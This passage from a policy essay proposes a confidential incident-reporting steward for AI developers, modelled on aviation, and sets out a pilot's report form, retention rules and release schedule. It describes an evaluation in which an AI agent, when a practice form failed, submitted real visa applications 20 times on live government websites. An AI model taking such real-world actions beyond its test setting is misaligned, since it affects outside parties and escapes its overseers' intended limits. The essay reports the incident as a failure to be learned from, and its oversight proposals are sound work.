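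Pilots often know that they have made a mistake, whereas Anthropic did not notice the tip for ten weeks. Mint reports that an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Airlines search flight recordings for unnoticed events, and developers can search logs in the same way. Developers can also repeat the test. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. Airlines cannot repeat a real flight a thousand times, so unnoticed failures may be easier to study in AI if developers keep complete logs.

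AI developers replace their models within months, whereas airliners can fly for decades. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, posted about Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, the day the police learned what Haiku 4.5 had done. He has since used Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1. A lesson about how one model behaves may be out of date before a slow steward publishes it. But both forms went out partly because of how Anthropic set up its tests. One test relied on a practice page that failed, the other had instructions that did not forbid submitting forms, and both gave the model access to live websites. A developer can easily repeat these mistakes with its next model, so reports should describe the test at least as carefully as the model.

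AI engineers, unlike pilots, also have no licence that a regulator could promise not to suspend in return for a report. Developers could instead copy the American railways and agree not to discipline staff for honest reports. Companies are harder to reward. A regulator could treat those that report early more leniently, but that would not stop private lawsuits. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case OpenAI calls "completely without merit". CHIRP and CIRAS offer no waiver, but they probably receive fewer confessions. The difficulty of rewarding reporters seems the most serious of the differences, and only a legislature could fully address it.

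Finally, some developers are preparing to sell shares. Anthropic confirmed its planned listing on 26 October. Its registration statement lists investigations, enforcement actions and possible selective targeting by government bodies among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Lawyers at a company preparing to list will want to check anything it writes about its failures, which could delay a report by weeks. Still, many airlines with public shareholders share their data, and investors may react worse if they first hear of an incident from the police. A report to a steward would not replace any disclosure the company owes its investors. The fear of selective targeting is another reason to keep the reports away from agencies that can punish the company.

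### A one-year pilot

Developers could pilot this before Congress passes any new protection. Whichever body ran the pilot would have to rely on contracts, so it should collect little data and delete it early.

It would cover control incidents and near misses, as the federal guidance defines them, in training, testing and internal use. It would exclude customers' conversations, dangerous instructions and working attack code. Developers would still report to the authorities and notify victims as usual. Six developers and a few companies that build tests would be enough to start.

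The form could have ten fields. Public information about the visa forms already fills nine of them:

| Field | Visa forms |
|---|---|
| Dates of the event and of its discovery | May and August; late September |
| Task | Fill in a practice government form |
| Relevant instructions | Not public |
| What the agent could reach | Live websites |
| First obstacle | The practice form failed to open or closed |
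| What the agent did, and how often | Submitted the real form 20 times |
| What limited the harm | The applications were incomplete |
| How staff found out | Probably a review of transcripts |
| Outsiders affected, and when they were told | State Department, 8 October |
| What the developer changed | Cut live web access in all internal evaluations until monitoring is reliable |

The analyst would call about the missing instructions and ask why the practice form had failed. A separate sheet would hold the contact's name and the developer's code number.

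The steward would destroy the contact's name 30 days after asking its last question. It would keep the code numbers on a separate system so that it could recognise repeated failures and evaluate the results. Three months after the pilot ended, it would destroy the code numbers and the full reports. Developers would keep their own logs for at least 18 months. If PJ Media's dates are right, some of the visa applications were 13 months old when Anthropic found them, so a developer that kept logs for only a year could already have deleted the evidence.

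Releases would follow this schedule:

1. Within one working day of a report, members get a short warning and, where possible, a search to run on their logs.
2. Within 30 days, they get a disguised account that the reporting developer has checked. The steward leaves out the details of any flaw that is still open.
3. Within 90 days, the steward publishes the account, unless the developer shows that this would expose an unrepaired flaw or identify it.
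4. At the end of the year, the steward publishes totals, but only those that pass its disclosure rules.

Every month, members would also run one new search, whether or not anyone had reported an incident.

Six full-time staff should be enough for a pilot this small: a director, two analysts who have worked with AI agents, an engineer to write the searches, a security specialist and a lawyer. None of them should work for a developer during the pilot or for a year afterwards. An outside evaluator should judge the results, since the steward would want its pilot to succeed.

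The members should agree in advance that any of three results would count as failure:

- After nine months, fewer than four of the six developers have reported an incident or near miss that was not already public. The scheme would then mostly be distributing news.
- By the end of the year, the evaluator cannot find three changes to tests or controls that developers made because of another member's report. Developers would have to show the evaluator the old and new versions, because it is easy to claim that a report was useful.
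- Outside readers with AI search tools correctly name the developer in at least five of 12 disguised accounts. If each developer were equally likely, random guesses would do this well only about 4 percent of the time.

If the readers succeed, the steward should stop publishing individual accounts, but members could continue to run its searches on their own logs.
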